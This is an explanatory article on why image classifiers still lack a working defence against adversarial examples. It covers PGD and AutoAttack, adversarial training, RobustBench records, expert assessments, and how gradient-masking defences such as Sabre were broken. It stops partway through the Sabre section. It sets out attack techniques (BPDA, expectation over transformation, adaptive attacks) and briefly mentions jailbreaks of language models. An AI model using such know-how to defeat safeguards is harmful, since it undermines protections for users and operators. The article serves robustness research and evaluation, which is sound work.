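# Why image classifiers still lack a working defence against adversarial examples

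## What is an adversarial example, and what would count as a working defence?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". Nearly all classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers tune the weights on labelled photographs until the classifier gets most of the labels right. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly, choosing the change so that the classifier mislabels it. A person who compares the altered picture with the original usually sees no difference. Researchers have tried for more than a decade to build classifiers that resist such changes, but have not succeeded even for thumbnail-sized images.

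### Images as points in a space

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, the dataset on which researchers test most defences, consists of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so each image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. If we treat those numbers as coordinates, each image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Two images that differ slightly in every pixel value are close together in that space.

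A classifier is a function on this space. For CIFAR-10, it computes ten scores at each point, one per class, and assigns the class with the highest score. Because it labels every point, including the vast majority that look like television static, it divides the whole space into ten regions. The surface where two regions meet is a decision boundary. If the classifier labels a photograph of a frog correctly, the photograph lies somewhere inside the "frog" region, but it may be so close to the boundary that a short step in the right direction crosses it.

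### How researchers found the problem

Attacks on learned classifiers predate current neural networks. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, trace them to 2004, when researchers got spam past simple filters by editing the messages. Two papers from 2013 gave the subject its present form.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) describes an attack on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack changed an image of a 3 in small steps, each in the direction that lowered the score for "3" fastest, and pulled the image back whenever the total change exceeded a fixed limit. The classifier soon classified the image as a 7, though it only slightly resembled one. The same method worked on a detector of malicious PDF files, where adding five to ten keywords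 was almost always enough to get a file past the linear version.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which found that a change too small to see could make a deep network misclassify an image. For an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest perturbation r such that the network assigned l to x + r. They perturbed a random selection of pictures that AlexNet, then a leading network for photographs, had classified correctly, and it labelled the altered pictures as ostriches. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

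Random noise did far less damage than adversarial changes. Accuracy was still 51% on handwritten digits covered with noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large brought it to 0%. Images made to fool one network also fooled a second one between 2% and 87% of the time, depending on the pair.

### The attacker's problem

Most later work turns the question around. Instead of looking for the smallest change that succeeds, the attacker fixes how large a change may be and looks for the most damaging one. Damage here means the loss L, a number that grows as the classifier's output gets worse. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label y. With δ for the perturbation, the problem is:

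maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The attacker must also keep every pixel value within the valid range. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and the bars stand for a measure of size. Two measures are common. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 8/255 lets a value of 100 move to between 92 and 108, and all 3,072 values may move at once. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual CIFAR-10 budget for ℓ2 is 0.5. Spread evenly, that allows a change of a little over two brightness steps per value, but the attacker may also concentrate the change in a few pixels.

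*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defences, adopted these two budgets, along with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The budgets are meant to be small enough that no change within them alters what the picture shows. Large budgets make the task meaningless, because an attacker who can shift each value by more than half the range can turn any picture uniformly grey.

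The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which is really gradient ascent because the attacker wants to increase the loss. For an ℓ∞ budget, it works as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the loss and its gradient with respect to the pixel values. The gradient shows, for each of the 3,072 values, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. Training a network uses the same calculation, but there it is the weights that change.
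3. Move every value by a fixed step α, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative. Only the sign matters, because the budget lets every value use its full step.
4. Project: set any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, with Π for the projection:

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) )

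With a budget of ε = 8/255 and a step size of α = 2/255, a pixel value that starts at its original level and keeps moving in the same direction reaches the edge of the budget in four steps. The fast gradient sign method, a cruder attack, takes a single step of size ε.

PGD may not find the worst perturbation, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much this matters by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different peaks of very similar height, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues took this as evidence that PGD comes close to the best any gradient-based attack can do, though they granted that isolated higher peaks might exist.

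### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under every perturbation within the budget. Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, and infeasible in practice for large ones, so researchers estimate it by running an attack and counting the images the classifier still gets right. That count includes both images that have no adversarial example within the budget and images for which the attack failed to find one, so the true robust accuracy can be lower than the measured figure but not higher.

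For example, one network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation within a given distance changes the prediction. The share of images with such a guarantee is a lower bound on robust accuracy, often well below the true value. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) points out that a single counterexample refutes a certificate but not a measured accuracy of 46%, which already allows for successful attacks on more than half the images.

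The tightness of the upper bound depends on the attacker's knowledge and effort. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights and its defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and look at the outputs. Researchers judge defences in the white-box setting because a defence that relies on secrecy fails once its design leaks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also studies a particular defence and designs the attack for it. For instance, if a defence blurs each image before classifying it, an adaptive attacker includes the blurring in the gradient calculation.

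Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and results from different attackers are hard to compare. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that begin with large steps, halve them when progress stalls, and resume from the best point so far. The first maximises cross-entropy, whose gradient rounds to zero when a network is extremely confident, leaving the attack no direction to follow. The second maximises a loss built from ratios of score differences, which stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by a constant.

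The choice can greatly change the measured accuracy. One model kept 79.67% accuracy under the first attack and 41.16% under the second. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. For the model from Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, so PGD had come fairly close. AutoAttack has since become the common benchmark, but its designers proposed it as a minimal test, not as the strongest possible attack.

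### Adversarial training

The most durable defence so far is adversarial training, which means training the network on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a single formula with two nested problems, where θ stands for the weights and E for the average over images and labels:

minimise over θ: E [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem described above, and the outer minimum is the defender's. Training alternates between the two. For each batch of training images, the developer runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, which keep their original labels. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation theory, shows that under suitable conditions the gradient at the worst perturbation can be used to reduce the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not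 strictly meet those conditions, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

The network now has to keep a whole box around each training image on the correct side of the boundary, not just the image itself. That takes a more complicated boundary, which requires a larger network. Very small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way gave every image the same label. Their large CIFAR-10 network had a standard accuracy of 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Adversarial training also gave it the 45.8% accuracy under attack that I quoted above, which ordinary training can't reach.

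Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training. Each PGD step requires one forward pass through the network to get the loss and one backward pass to get the gradient. Ordinary training needs one such pair per batch, while adversarial training with T attack steps needs T + 1, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). Ten steps are now common on CIFAR-10, which would mean eleven times as much computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the factor at nine. A figure below eleven is plausible, since an attack step needs gradients only for the pixels and can skip those for the weights. Adversarial training also needs larger networks, which further increases the computation. *SORA* (2026), a paper on reducing the computation adversarial training requires,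 still describes it as "a major barrier" to wider use.

### Discriminative and generative classifiers

Everything so far concerns discriminative classifiers, which learn only p(y|x), the probability of each label y given the image x. They learn what separates the classes but not how likely the image itself is.

A generative classifier learns p(x|y), how probable the image is under each label, and combines this with p(y), how common the label is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each label:

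p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

The denominator p(x) is the same for every label, so the classifier picks the label with the largest p(x|y)p(y). If all classes are equally common, as in CIFAR-10, only p(x|y) matters.

The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) compares a discriminative classifier to someone who tells German from Portuguese by a few features that differ, and a generative classifier to someone who has learned to speak both. The first person may hear Finnish and confidently call it German, while the second can notice that it is neither. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, used this property of generative classifiers to reject images that were improbable under the model.

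Modern generative classifiers often use diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, which learn to remove noise from images. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, classify an image by adding random noise to it and having the model predict that noise under each possible label. They then choose the label with the smallest average error. This takes many passes through the network per image, while a discriminative classifier needs only one.

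### What a solution would look like

A working defence would bring robust accuracy close to standard accuracy while keeping standard accuracy near that of an ordinary network. Without the second condition, a classifier that labels every image "frog" would qualify, because no attack can change its output and its robust and standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 are both 10%.

The target for robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 may be somewhat below 100%. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network, and estimated that human accuracy on attacked images levels off at around 90%. Roughly a tenth of the altered images no longer fitted their original labels, so a classifier that disagreed with those labels was not clearly wrong. If the estimate holds, a classifier with about 90% robust accuracy would match people, and its remaining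 errors would reflect flaws in the test more than flaws in the classifier.

A classifier with high average robustness can also be easy to attack on particular images. Jung and Szyller deliberately mislabelled 1% of the training images, choosing ones near a decision boundary, and then applied adversarial training. Perturbations within the usual budget restored the original label for 91% of the mislabelled images that the network had learned, while attacks on ordinary test images succeeded 37% of the time. These artificial cases were chosen because they were likely to be fragile, so the 91% figure is not an estimate for natural images. Still, anyone who relies on a classifier for particular images needs to know more than its average robustness.

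Finally, people other than the defence's inventors have to measure its robust accuracy. Every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, so a high score can mean a strong defence or a weak attack, and inventors have little reason to keep looking for an attack that lowers their score. RobustBench's maintainers run AutoAttack on each submitted model and invite others to try adaptive attacks. A defence would count as a solution for a given dataset and budget if its robust accuracy stayed near its standard accuracy after outsiders with full knowledge of how it works had seriously tried to break it.

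## Has progress really stalled?

Progress has slowed greatly but not stopped. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 66% between 2017 and 2020, but didn't reach 74% until 2024. Of the higher figures reported since, one is only slightly above 74% and another probably won't hold up against a stronger attack. Several experts say the field has stalled, while others think it has been using the wrong test.

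### The CIFAR-10 record

Because RobustBench runs AutoAttack on old and new models alike, its ranking also works as a history. When someone finds an attack that works better against a particular model, the ranking uses the lower figure. These are the main steps in the record at a budget of 8/255:

| Date | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap (points) | Log-odds of robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
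| June 2017 (ICLR 2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 43.1 | −0.24 |
| December 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | 30.2 | 0.39 |
| October 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | 25.2 | 0.66 |
| 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 22.6 | 0.88 |
| April 2024 (ICML 2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 20.0 | 1.03 |

The top row is the network from Mądry and colleagues, and the bottom row is the one from Bartoldson and colleagues, which still ranked first in April 2026.

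The last column is there because percentage points are a poor ruler near a ceiling, where each further point is usually harder to gain. For a robust accuracy p, the log-odds are:

ln( p / (1 − p) )

The log-odds of accuracy is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and it equals zero at 50%. A rise from 50% to 60% multiplies the ratio by 1.5, as does a rise from 80% to about 86%, so both add about 0.41 to the log-odds.

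The record's log-odds rose by 0.90 between June 2017 and October 2020, or about 0.27 a year. They rose by 0.37 between October 2020 and April 2024, or about 0.11 a year. Annual growth in the odds therefore fell from about 31% to about 11%.

The size of the slowdown depends somewhat on how one measures it. October 2020 was a high point, so splitting the record there makes earlier progress look faster. Splitting it at December 2019 gives a pace of 0.25 a year before and 0.15 after. The result also depends on the assumed ceiling. If human accuracy on attacked images levels off at around 90%, as Bartoldson and colleagues estimated, the distance to 90% is more relevant than the distance to 100%. Replacing 1 − p with 0.9 − p in the formula gives 0.31 a year before October 2020 and 0.14 after. With each of these methods, the pace drops by between 40% and 60%.

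In a crude projection, the record would have reached 90% around the middle of 2026 if the earlier rate of 0.27 had continued, but at the later rate it would reach 90% in about 2035.

Still, the rise from 44% to 74% is real progress, because it means the best model's error rate under attack fell by more than half, from 56% to 26%. By comparison, an ordinarily trained network listed on RobustBench has a standard accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero. The record-holders' standard accuracy also improved, so their gains in robustness did not require giving up further accuracy on unaltered images. But a gap of 20 points remains between standard and robust accuracy, and it has closed by only about a point and a half a year since October 2020.

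### Results since 2024

RobustBench can miss a breakthrough that nobody submits, and at least one published result is higher than any it lists. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2025) reported 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% standard accuracy. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to compare. Most earlier record-holders were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image.

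Switching from convolutional networks to transformers accounts for little of the gain. A mid-sized transformer trained for the usual time reached 71.31%, close to the 2023 record for convolutional networks. Wu and colleagues got the rest from a larger network and five times as much training. If we count their result as the record, the yearly gain in log-odds since October 2020 is still only about 0.10.

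In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) made a small but useful improvement to adversarial training by also rewarding the classifier for representing each attacked image internally the way a diffusion model represents the original. Robust accuracy rose from 71.31% to 72.03% for a transformer on CIFAR-10, and from 54.34% to 56.42% for a convolutional network on ImageNet. Standard accuracy rose in both cases.

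RobustBench also excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation loop when they classify an image. Huang and colleagues explain that this is because adaptive attacks often break these defences and testing them properly takes a lot of computation. As a result, they say, every competitive model on the ranking relies on adversarial training. A breakthrough of another kind would therefore not appear there.

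The boldest claim of 2026 comes from one of these excluded kinds. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports robust accuracies of 76.63% on CIFAR-10 and 50.44% on CIFAR-100 without any adversarial training. The network consists of oscillators instead of ordinary artificial neurons. Each oscillator is like a small arrow that starts in a random direction and turns step by step in response to the image and the arrows around it. If a perturbation pushes a few arrows off course, their neighbours should pull them back. Before learning any labels, the network learns to predict one altered view of an image from another. Because the starting directions are random, the attack used to test the network averages its gradient over 20 random starts.

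The 76.63% is probably too high. Habibi and colleagues also tried images that PGD had altered to fool an ordinary network, and these brought robust accuracy down to 70.59%. An attacker who knows everything about a classifier can use such images too, so a white-box attack that does worse than they do has missed some adversarial examples. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the figure further. A 2021 defence on RobustBench had a similar drop. It scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been the record until 2024, and fell to 64.20% once the attack included images made for a related network.

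The network's robustness also depends heavily on how many dimensions its arrows turn in. With two dimensions, standard accuracy is 86.81% and robust accuracy is 76.63%. With four, standard accuracy rises to 92.06% but robust accuracy falls to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues conjecture that two-dimensional arrows constrain each other so tightly that individual features can't follow the attacker's gradient. That could make the network robust, or it could just cause gradient attacks to get stuck. They have some evidence against the second explanation: an attack that uses no gradients did worse than AutoAttack, and PGD kept finding more adversarial examples as it took more steps. Outside researchers will have to attack the network to settle the question. Even if the robust accuracy holds up, the two-dimensional network's standard accuracy is about seven points below the RobustBench leader's.

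An earlier candidate defence, which combined predictions from many versions and layers of a network, attracted a lot of attention in 2024. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), it was only very slightly robust and did not lead to a new family of working defences.

### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 is the easiest of the standard tests. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes, and the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66%, with a standard accuracy of 75.22%. That entry dates from 2023 and was still first in April 2026. The best entry from October 2020 scored 36.88%, so the record rose by less than six points in five and a half years. The large transformer from Wu and colleagues does slightly better, with 44.07% robust and 82.45% standard accuracy, but it still misclassifies more than half of the attacked images.

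*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary models, reports that the highest score on ImageNet at the smaller budget of 4/255 is 62.12%, with a standard accuracy of 78.80%. The top-scoring network uses an add-on called MeanSparse, which flattens small variations in the signals inside a network that is already robust.

I expect the true figure to be a little lower, since it comes from AutoAttack alone. On CIFAR-10, a network with the same add-on scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack that worked around the add-on cut this to 73.10%, just below the record. On CIFAR-100, a similar attack lowered the score by 2.5 points.

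Few new models have appeared that could change these figures. Bunzel found in July 2026 that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024. The ImageNet models from RobustBench listed in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) also date from 2024 or earlier.

Part of the slowdown may reflect less effort, because many researchers in this area have moved on to language models and adversarial training at the current scale is expensive. The problem may also have become harder, and the recent drop in new entries to the ranking doesn't show how much each cause contributed. But progress had already slowed between 2020 and 2024, when the ranking was still receiving dozens of new entries.

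### What robust models lose in standard accuracy

Papers on defences usually report the standard accuracy of the robust model but not what an ordinary network would have scored. Bunzel collected the missing comparison for 186 models on RobustBench, using published accuracies of ordinary networks. The shortfalls below are in percentage points:

| Test | Best ordinary model | Average shortfall of the ten most robust models against it | Average shortfall against an ordinary network of exactly the same design |
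|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 99.50% | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 99.50% | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 96.08% | 21.2 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 91.00% | 13.1 | 8.5 |

The third column shows what someone gives up by choosing a robust classifier today, since the best ordinary model is available to them. But that figure combines the loss from robustness with the loss from using a different and often weaker design. The last column holds the design fixed, so it comes closer to measuring the loss from adversarial training itself. It also covers every robust model with an exact match, including old ones, and CIFAR-100 has only ten such models.

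Bunzel also gives averages that include approximate matches, where an ordinary network of a related design stands in for a missing one. With these included, the CIFAR-100 average is 17.5 points, which looks too large. For the top-scoring model, it implies an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%, which is the figure Bunzel gives for the stand-in network on CIFAR-10, a much easier test. The table above therefore uses only exact matches.

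On CIFAR-10, the leading models have nearly closed this gap. The 2024 record-holder's clean accuracy of 93.68% is only about a point below that of the ordinary network on RobustBench. The comparison favours the record-holder, which is a much larger network and was trained with hundreds of millions of synthetic images. An ordinary network with the same advantages would presumably do better. Even so, the shortfall on CIFAR-10 is mostly in robust accuracy, while on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet clean accuracy also falls short.

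### What researchers say

The best-known claim that progress has stalled comes from Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many published defences. In 2024 he gave a talk to AI alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, as a cautionary tale. He showed a plot of the best CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack over time, on a log-odds scale. He said the trend had made him optimistic in 2020, because it seemed to lead to about 90% by 2024. Instead, he said, "We plateaued." By his count, researchers had by then written over 9,000 papers in ten years.

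The record rose by about eight points between October 2020 and 2024, so "plateaued" is a bit too strong. But Carlini is right that progress fell short of its earlier rate. Based on the dates in the table above, that rate would have brought the record to about 84% by the middle of 2024, which is lower than his 90% but still ten points above the actual record.

Carlini also co-wrote a position paper that makes a similar point. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls robustness to small perturbations "largely unsolved". The paper mainly examines language models, through case studies such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. It treats image classifiers as the easier problem, which the field has already struggled with for a decade.

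The ICML 2026 version has a blunter title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. But that title refers to language models, and the abstract still describes progress on small perturbations only as "slow".

Statements like these can look more numerous than they are, because people repeat them. For example, *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) states that after some 9,000 papers, "no satisfactory long-term defenses were ever found", but its source is Carlini's talk, so it isn't an independent assessment.

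Other groups have reached similar conclusions with different arguments. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, wrote that "the development of defenses has stalled" and that the field seemed no closer to securing AI applications "beyond additional training". They looked at the 31 defences against altered inputs in an open-source toolkit from IBM, where two of the four authors work. They found that every one either filters inputs or changes the model. They also examined one published attack in detail, which the next part discusses further.

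In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) found "not much progress" and noted that adversarial training, one of the earliest ideas, was still the most effective. He presents the piece as a personal view.

A more recent paper, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026), briefly reviews defences in an appendix. In the re-evaluations it covers, adaptive attacks defeated most of the defences tested. Of those that survived, adversarial training works to a degree but scales poorly and reduces standard accuracy, while certified defences usually guarantee robustness over too small a distance from the original image. The paper concludes that no defence yet combines scale, guarantees and practical robustness. That standard is higher than a good score on CIFAR-10, since it concerns deployed systems and a range of attacks.

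*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) attributes the lack of progress to a cycle in which each defence counters one attack and the next attack bypasses it.

Literature surveys reach milder conclusions. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) sorts defences for image classification and object detection into families, and matches each to the attacks and datasets on which it has worked. It concludes that no single mechanism handles every attack.

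The survey is less useful as evidence of how well the defences work, because it relies heavily on their inventors' results. Its entry on defensive distillation, an early method that trains a network on another network's probabilities, repeats the original claim that attack success fell from 95% to under 0.5%. The entry doesn't mention that later attackers got past the defence.

Xu, Lu and Wang (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Examples in Computer Vision*, are the most positive, describing "significant progress" in understanding and countering attacks, but they report that researchers have not agreed on why adversarial examples exist. They also list defences' demand for resources and failure to carry over to other tasks as open problems. Their survey deliberately covers only classic and representative work.

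None of these surveys says outright that there has been no major breakthrough. The blunt statements come from talks, position papers and opinion pieces. All of these sources are expert judgements or literature reviews, not polls of researchers. The RobustBench record is better evidence of the pace of progress than any of them. The experts are more useful for judging whether robust accuracy at 8/255 is worth measuring, which the record can't show.

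### Is it the right test?

Critics of the small-perturbation test disagree about what is wrong with it. Carlini suggested in his talk that the problem may have been too hard, since the attacker has full access to the model and controls every pixel.

Borji thinks that testing only against changes within a fixed distance limit is too narrow. A slight rotation barely changes a picture to a person, but it changes many pixel values by a lot and so falls far outside the limit. A change within the limit can still remove an edge that matters. Real attackers also have little reason to keep a change invisible if nobody is looking at the images, as in a system that checks millions of faces automatically. Borji argues that researchers have been busy patching existing kinds of network because of this narrow test. He would rather look for new kinds that cope with rotation, blur, shadow and visible changes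 as well.

His examples show that passing the test would not be enough, but not that failing it is harmless. An attacker who may also make larger or different changes can still use every small change that fooled the classifier, so robust accuracy can only stay the same or fall. Rando and colleagues describe robustness within a fixed budget as a necessary but not sufficient condition. They also defend it as a scientific problem, because it is precise enough for researchers to measure progress and compare methods.

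Carlini's example was a photograph of a cat that a network labels as guacamole after a tiny change. He too said that nobody is going to attack anyone that way. He was concerned that a model can fail so badly at something any five-year-old can do.

Eykholt and colleagues object for a different reason. They think researchers are too lenient with attacks and too strict with defences. A new defence has to protect an isolated model against an attacker who knows everything about it, while a new attack may assume that knowledge.

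Eykholt and colleagues' main example, which does not involve images, is a published attack on a hospital system that flags suspicious requests for patient records. A staff member sends extra requests, chosen so that the system overlooks the one they want to hide. In the version where the attacker has only part of the access log, they need roughly 30% of a week's entries, or nearly 25,000 requests. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor working seven days a week would see about 140. They also ask how a doctor or nurse would get hold of the detection model and query it repeatedly without anyone noticing. Someone with that much access could probably bypass the model altogether.

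They propose defending the whole system instead. Attackers usually have to probe a model before they can fool it, and that probing looks different from normal use, so an operator can detect and block it. This seems right for many deployed systems, and it means that 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is a poor measure of the risk to a particular product.

Monitoring can stop an attack, but it does not make the classifier any harder to fool. It also works only if the attacker has to query the operator's own copy of the model repeatedly. An attacker who has downloaded the same weights, or who uses adversarial examples made for a similar network, may need only a single query.

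## Why do so many published defences fail when others test them?

Nearly every defence that outsiders have re-tested was weaker than its inventors reported, and many gave no protection at all. Faulty evaluation may therefore be one reason there is still no working defence, because researchers may have spent years building on false results.

### Gradient masking

PGD and most other strong attacks use the gradient to determine how to change each pixel value. A defence masks its gradients if following them no longer leads towards nearby adversarial examples. The attack then fails and the measured robust accuracy is high, even though the adversarial examples still exist.

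Suppose, for example, that a defence rounds every pixel value, from 0 to 1, to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a pixel value almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD's steps leave the image unchanged. But a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, lets an attacker move a value from 0.74 to 0.76, which changes the rounded value from 0.7 to 0.8. The network then receives a change about three times the budget. If pixel values are evenly spread, about 63% are close enough to a rounding threshold for this to work.

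*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can mask gradients, and a way around each.

Some defences, like the rounding one, include a step g that has no useful gradient. If g(x) is close to x, the attacker can run the image forwards through the real defence but pretend, when calculating the gradient, that g does nothing:

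∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

The result is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. This trick is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

Other defences change the image at random before classifying it, so a gradient calculated from one random draw may be useless for the next. The attacker can average the gradient over many draws instead, a method called expectation over transformation.

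A third group of defences runs the image through a long loop of calculations, such as a search for a similar "clean" image. The gradient can shrink to nothing or grow extremely large as it passes back through the loop. An attacker can do without the loop's gradient by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

Gradient masking can also happen by accident, so Athalye and colleagues listed signs that something is wrong with a test:

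- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attack that doesn't use the defence's gradients does better than one that does.
- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't lower accuracy, or an unlimited one doesn't bring it to zero.

The oscillator network from Habibi and colleagues shows the second sign, because images made for an ordinary network fooled it more often.

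### Re-testing defences in groups

Athalye and colleagues then tested defences accepted for the 2018 ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, including all nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks fully defeated six of these, cutting their accuracy to between 0% and 9%. The seventh, tested on handwritten digits, kept 55% accuracy.

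The two defences that did not mask their gradients both used adversarial training. The original method from Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, consistent with the original claims. A variant that trained partly on one-step attacks, which take less computation, kept only 15%, even though the attacker was limited to about half the usual perturbation size.

This study covered all the defences of one type presented at one conference in one year, so it gives a better idea of the failure rate than studies of defences chosen because they looked suspicious to an attacker. However, the sample is small, and the defences date from a time when few inventors knew how to test for masking.

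Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defence papers tried adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether the newer defences held up, they chose thirteen from the ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences that each illustrated a different idea, and reported on all of them, whatever the result.

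All thirteen defences had much lower accuracy than their inventors had claimed. Tramèr and colleagues could reduce the accuracy of most to that of a network without the defence. The inventors of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

The attacks that broke these defences required no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the defences' inventors had tried. Many inventors had reused an adaptive attack that had broken some earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Others had attacked a complicated defence as a whole, although only one or two of its parts had any effect.

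Some evaluations used attacks that maximised the wrong loss, which is a separate problem from masking. If a higher loss doesn't mean the image is closer to being misclassified, even a perfect search for the highest loss can fail. This happens with defences that add "dummy" classes to a classifier as decoys. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) explains that standard attacks, including AutoAttack, look for the easiest label other than the right one. That label is the dummy class, so the attack stops there without harming the defender, and the defence looks much more robust than it is.

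One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, masked gradients on purpose. It keeps the k largest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the image changes which signals survive, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is of little use. RobustBench lists one such network with 18.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 7.40% under a longer attack that relies mainly on random search. Tramèr and colleagues' attack reduced a different k-Winners-Take-All network to 0.16% robust accuracy, even though it had also been adversarially trained.

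That last result is striking because adversarial training alone usually gives networks of the same design at least 40% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same thing in several of the defences. Adversarial training only works if the attack used in training finds adversarial examples. If a second defence masks the gradients, the attack fails during training too, and the network never learns to resist an attack that works.

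### Sabre, a defence broken four times

In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference, accepted a paper on a defence called Sabre, which processes each image before passing it to an adversarially trained network. The paper reported that on CIFAR-10, with the usual limit on how much an attacker can change each image, the best attacks succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the best earlier defence.

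In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) pointed out that some of the defence paper's results were impossible. The defence paper reported about 92.66% accuracy against an attacker who could change each pixel by half the brightness range, which is enough to turn any image uniformly grey. It also reported that accuracy on a dataset of spoken commands rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% with one. Carlini found both problems by giving GPT-4, a language model from 2023, a screenshot of the paper and a published checklist for testing defences. The reviewers had apparently missed them.

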